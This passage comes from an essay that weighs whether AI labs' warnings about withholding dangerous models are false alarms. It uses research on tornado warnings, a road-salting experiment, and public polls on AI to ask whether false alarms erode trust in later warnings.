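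The likelihood ratio again limits how much hindsight should change our judgement. The lack of observed harm from GPT-2 lowers confidence in the judgement of the people who withheld it by 7 to 17 points, on the reading of their warning that seems fairest. Anyone who moves from that record to near-total disbelief is either assuming that OpenAI was almost certain of harm or giving the result too much weight. Likewise, the autumn's cyberattacks add little support for Anthropic's April decision, because the attackers seem to have used other tools.

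## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" and said people were "starting to discount these predictions". But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some AI safety groups were courting online presenters, including the hosts of the science channel Veritasium, because they thought the speed of AI progress would make audiences more receptive. Whether the earlier warnings were true doesn't settle who is right, because people's response to new warnings doesn't depend only on the accuracy of old ones.

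Much of the research on false alarms concerns weather warnings, because forecasters issue them often and record which ones turn out to be false.

### Shocks, sirens and icy roads

In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), volunteers received a series of warnings that an electric shock was coming. In some versions, they could act to protect themselves. After a false alarm, they reacted with less fear to the next warning.

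A calmer pulse doesn't prove that somebody has stopped believing a warning. In 1971 Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid, and gave half of them another stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock. The heart rates of those given the task then showed less fear of the shock, though they had just as much reason to expect it.

Tornadoes are a harsher test, because people who ignore a warning can die. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, in which nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warned period. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more,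 other things being equal. Longer notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms raised them, so the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by warning more readily.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they did when the siren sounded, which casualty figures don't show. They telephoned households in the counties concerned within weeks of each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, and completed 804 interviews. People were less likely to have sheltered where the official share of false alarms was higher, and the estimated effect is large. In a county where 60 people sheltered for every 40 who did nothing, ten more percentage points of false alarms would change the split to about 48 to 52.

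Yet about 65% of the people they interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a scale of ten, although more than half the warnings in most of the areas were false. How often people thought false alarms happened did not predict what they did. People may learn from experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that keeps people from sheltering. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, and their response rate was only 11%.

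Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used online surveys of 4,162 people in the American Southeast and found that the share of false tornado warnings in respondents' counties did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. That share averaged about 87%, though respondents put it at about 39% for their area. Chance is unlikely to explain why this result differs from that of Trainor and colleagues. Their telephone interviews imply that ten more percentage points of false alarms cut the odds of taking any action by about 18%, while the online surveys are consistent with a cut of about 6% at most. Memory may be part of the reason, since the interviews were about a storm a few weeks earlier and the surveys were not.

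Lim and colleagues also asked people how they would react after a false alarm, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. I would not rely on that answer, and neither should a weather office, because saying you will follow a warning takes much less effort than following it.

 The same respondents said that relief and gratitude rose most when a warning came to nothing, and that anger hardly changed.

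Residents of Carnation, a town whose evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off for no reason, have become less tolerant of false alarms. The mayor told Nautilus that he waits at the evacuation site each time and finds that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to check whether an alarm was real. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% of respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting. Waiting to check can be fatal in a flood, but it is a sensible response to a press release about an AI model.

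An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. For *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had University of Washington students manage road maintenance through 60 simulated winter nights, and analysed results from 354 students. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth its cost when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer aid, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salt.

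| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Trust in the forecast (1 to 6) | Influence of the advice (1.00 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found that students trusted a forecast more when it gave fewer false alarms, though by less than half a point. The students with the fewest false alarms trusted it most, but the advice they received did not influence them, probably because it told them to leave roads unsalted on nights when salting was plainly worthwhile. LeClerc and Joslyn described the cry-wolf effect as moderate. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*,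 they called their work the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment for such an effect in weather decisions.

Even the best possible advice in this game was a false alarm on 64% of the nights when it recommended salt. This is because a precaution that costs a fifth as much as the loss it prevents is worth taking when the chance of that loss is at least one in five. Sensible warnings about losses much larger than the cost of preventing them will usually be false alarms.

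Other experiments found similar effects from forecasts that warn too often. In an online study by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, people who had experienced a forecast prone to false alarms invested less in protection when it warned them. Those whose forecast tended to miss bad weather invested more even when it gave no warning. In *Weathering Climate Change* (2025), Surendra, Cole and Harigaya found that farmers also revised their view of a forecast's accuracy after false alarms.

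### What polls and experiments show about AI

Public concern about AI has not fallen as companies have released one model after another without disaster, which suggests that false alarms have not worn out the public. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern rose around the time ChatGPT appeared and then stayed about level.

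According to Fortune, three separate polling series showed American opinion on data centres moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The shift to majority opposition came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so Anthropic's warning can't have caused it.

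These polls rule out the simplest prediction, that concern must fall with each harmless release. But they are poor evidence about trust in warnings, because none of them asked whether people believe a company that calls its own model dangerous. A person can fear higher bills, want strict rules and think the talk of catastrophe is marketing, which is roughly Jones's position. Concern might also have risen further without the false alarms.

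Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closer in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed different headlines about AI to 10,800 participants in three online experiments, and those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it. So warnings could still raise concern years after GPT-2. But the experiments did not remind participants of earlier warnings, and a headline's effect on questionnaire answers may not last.

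Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests Roose's claim directly. Researchers could tell a random half of participants about GPT-2, show everyone the same announcement of a model withheld for safety, and compare how much each group believed it. They could also measure an action, such as whether participants choose to spend ten minutes updating their software, since the tornado studies suggest that what people say and what they do often differ.

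### How far the weather can stand in for AI

The counties in the southeastern surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Each warning was for a specific place and time, came from one official source, and was over within hours. Warnings about AI are rarer and vaguer, come from people who disagree with one another, and often have no date by which they could be judged false. Most also don't require ordinary people to do anything, so people have no wasted effort to resent.

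This makes it less likely that the public learns to ignore AI warnings through experience. Few people outside the field noticed GPT-2 in 2019, and nobody had to take protective action. People who do discount the warnings have probably heard about GPT-2 from a commentator, and their reaction will depend on how the commentator tells the story. Many people already think of a false alarm as an unjustified warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, but 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few accused forecasters of lying. The definition people gave did not predict whether they took protective action.

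Maintainers of open-source software receive frequent AI-written warnings about security flaws. They spent time on these reports even though most were wrong until early 2026, and Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel was evidently still reading them when they became good. By contrast, LeClerc found that students in an earlier version of the road-salting game who began with a run of bad forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. The difference may be that maintainers can test a report, whereas the students could only decide whether to believe the forecast.

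### Stating the odds

LeClerc gave some students the probability of freezing along with the aid's advice. Among those whose aid used the correct 20% threshold, the students who saw the probability followed the advice more often, and their decisions cost an expected $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who didn't. The best possible figure was $920, so showing the probability closed nearly half the gap. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms but made no significant difference.

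The January 2025 search for failed predictions advised AI safety advocates to stress their uncertainty, but a commenter objected that urgent political action is very hard to get if every message is hedged. In the road-salting game, people acted on the game's advice more when they knew how uncertain it was. But they saw a clear recommendation along with the probability, and a warning that gives only the uncertainty might do worse. The students were playing for a few dollars, with chances of freezing between 8% and 51%. People often treat much smaller chances as zero, and the game can't show how they would respond to a 1% chance of a very large disaster.

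A weather forecaster's percentages can also be checked against a record. If a forecaster has said 30% on hundreds of nights, listeners can compare those forecasts with the temperatures that followed and learn how much to trust the figure. Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate for human extinction has no comparable record. Listeners can still see from it that he thinks extinction is unlikely, which they can't learn from a phrase like "too dangerous to release", and a decade without disaster would be harder to present as proof that he was wrong.
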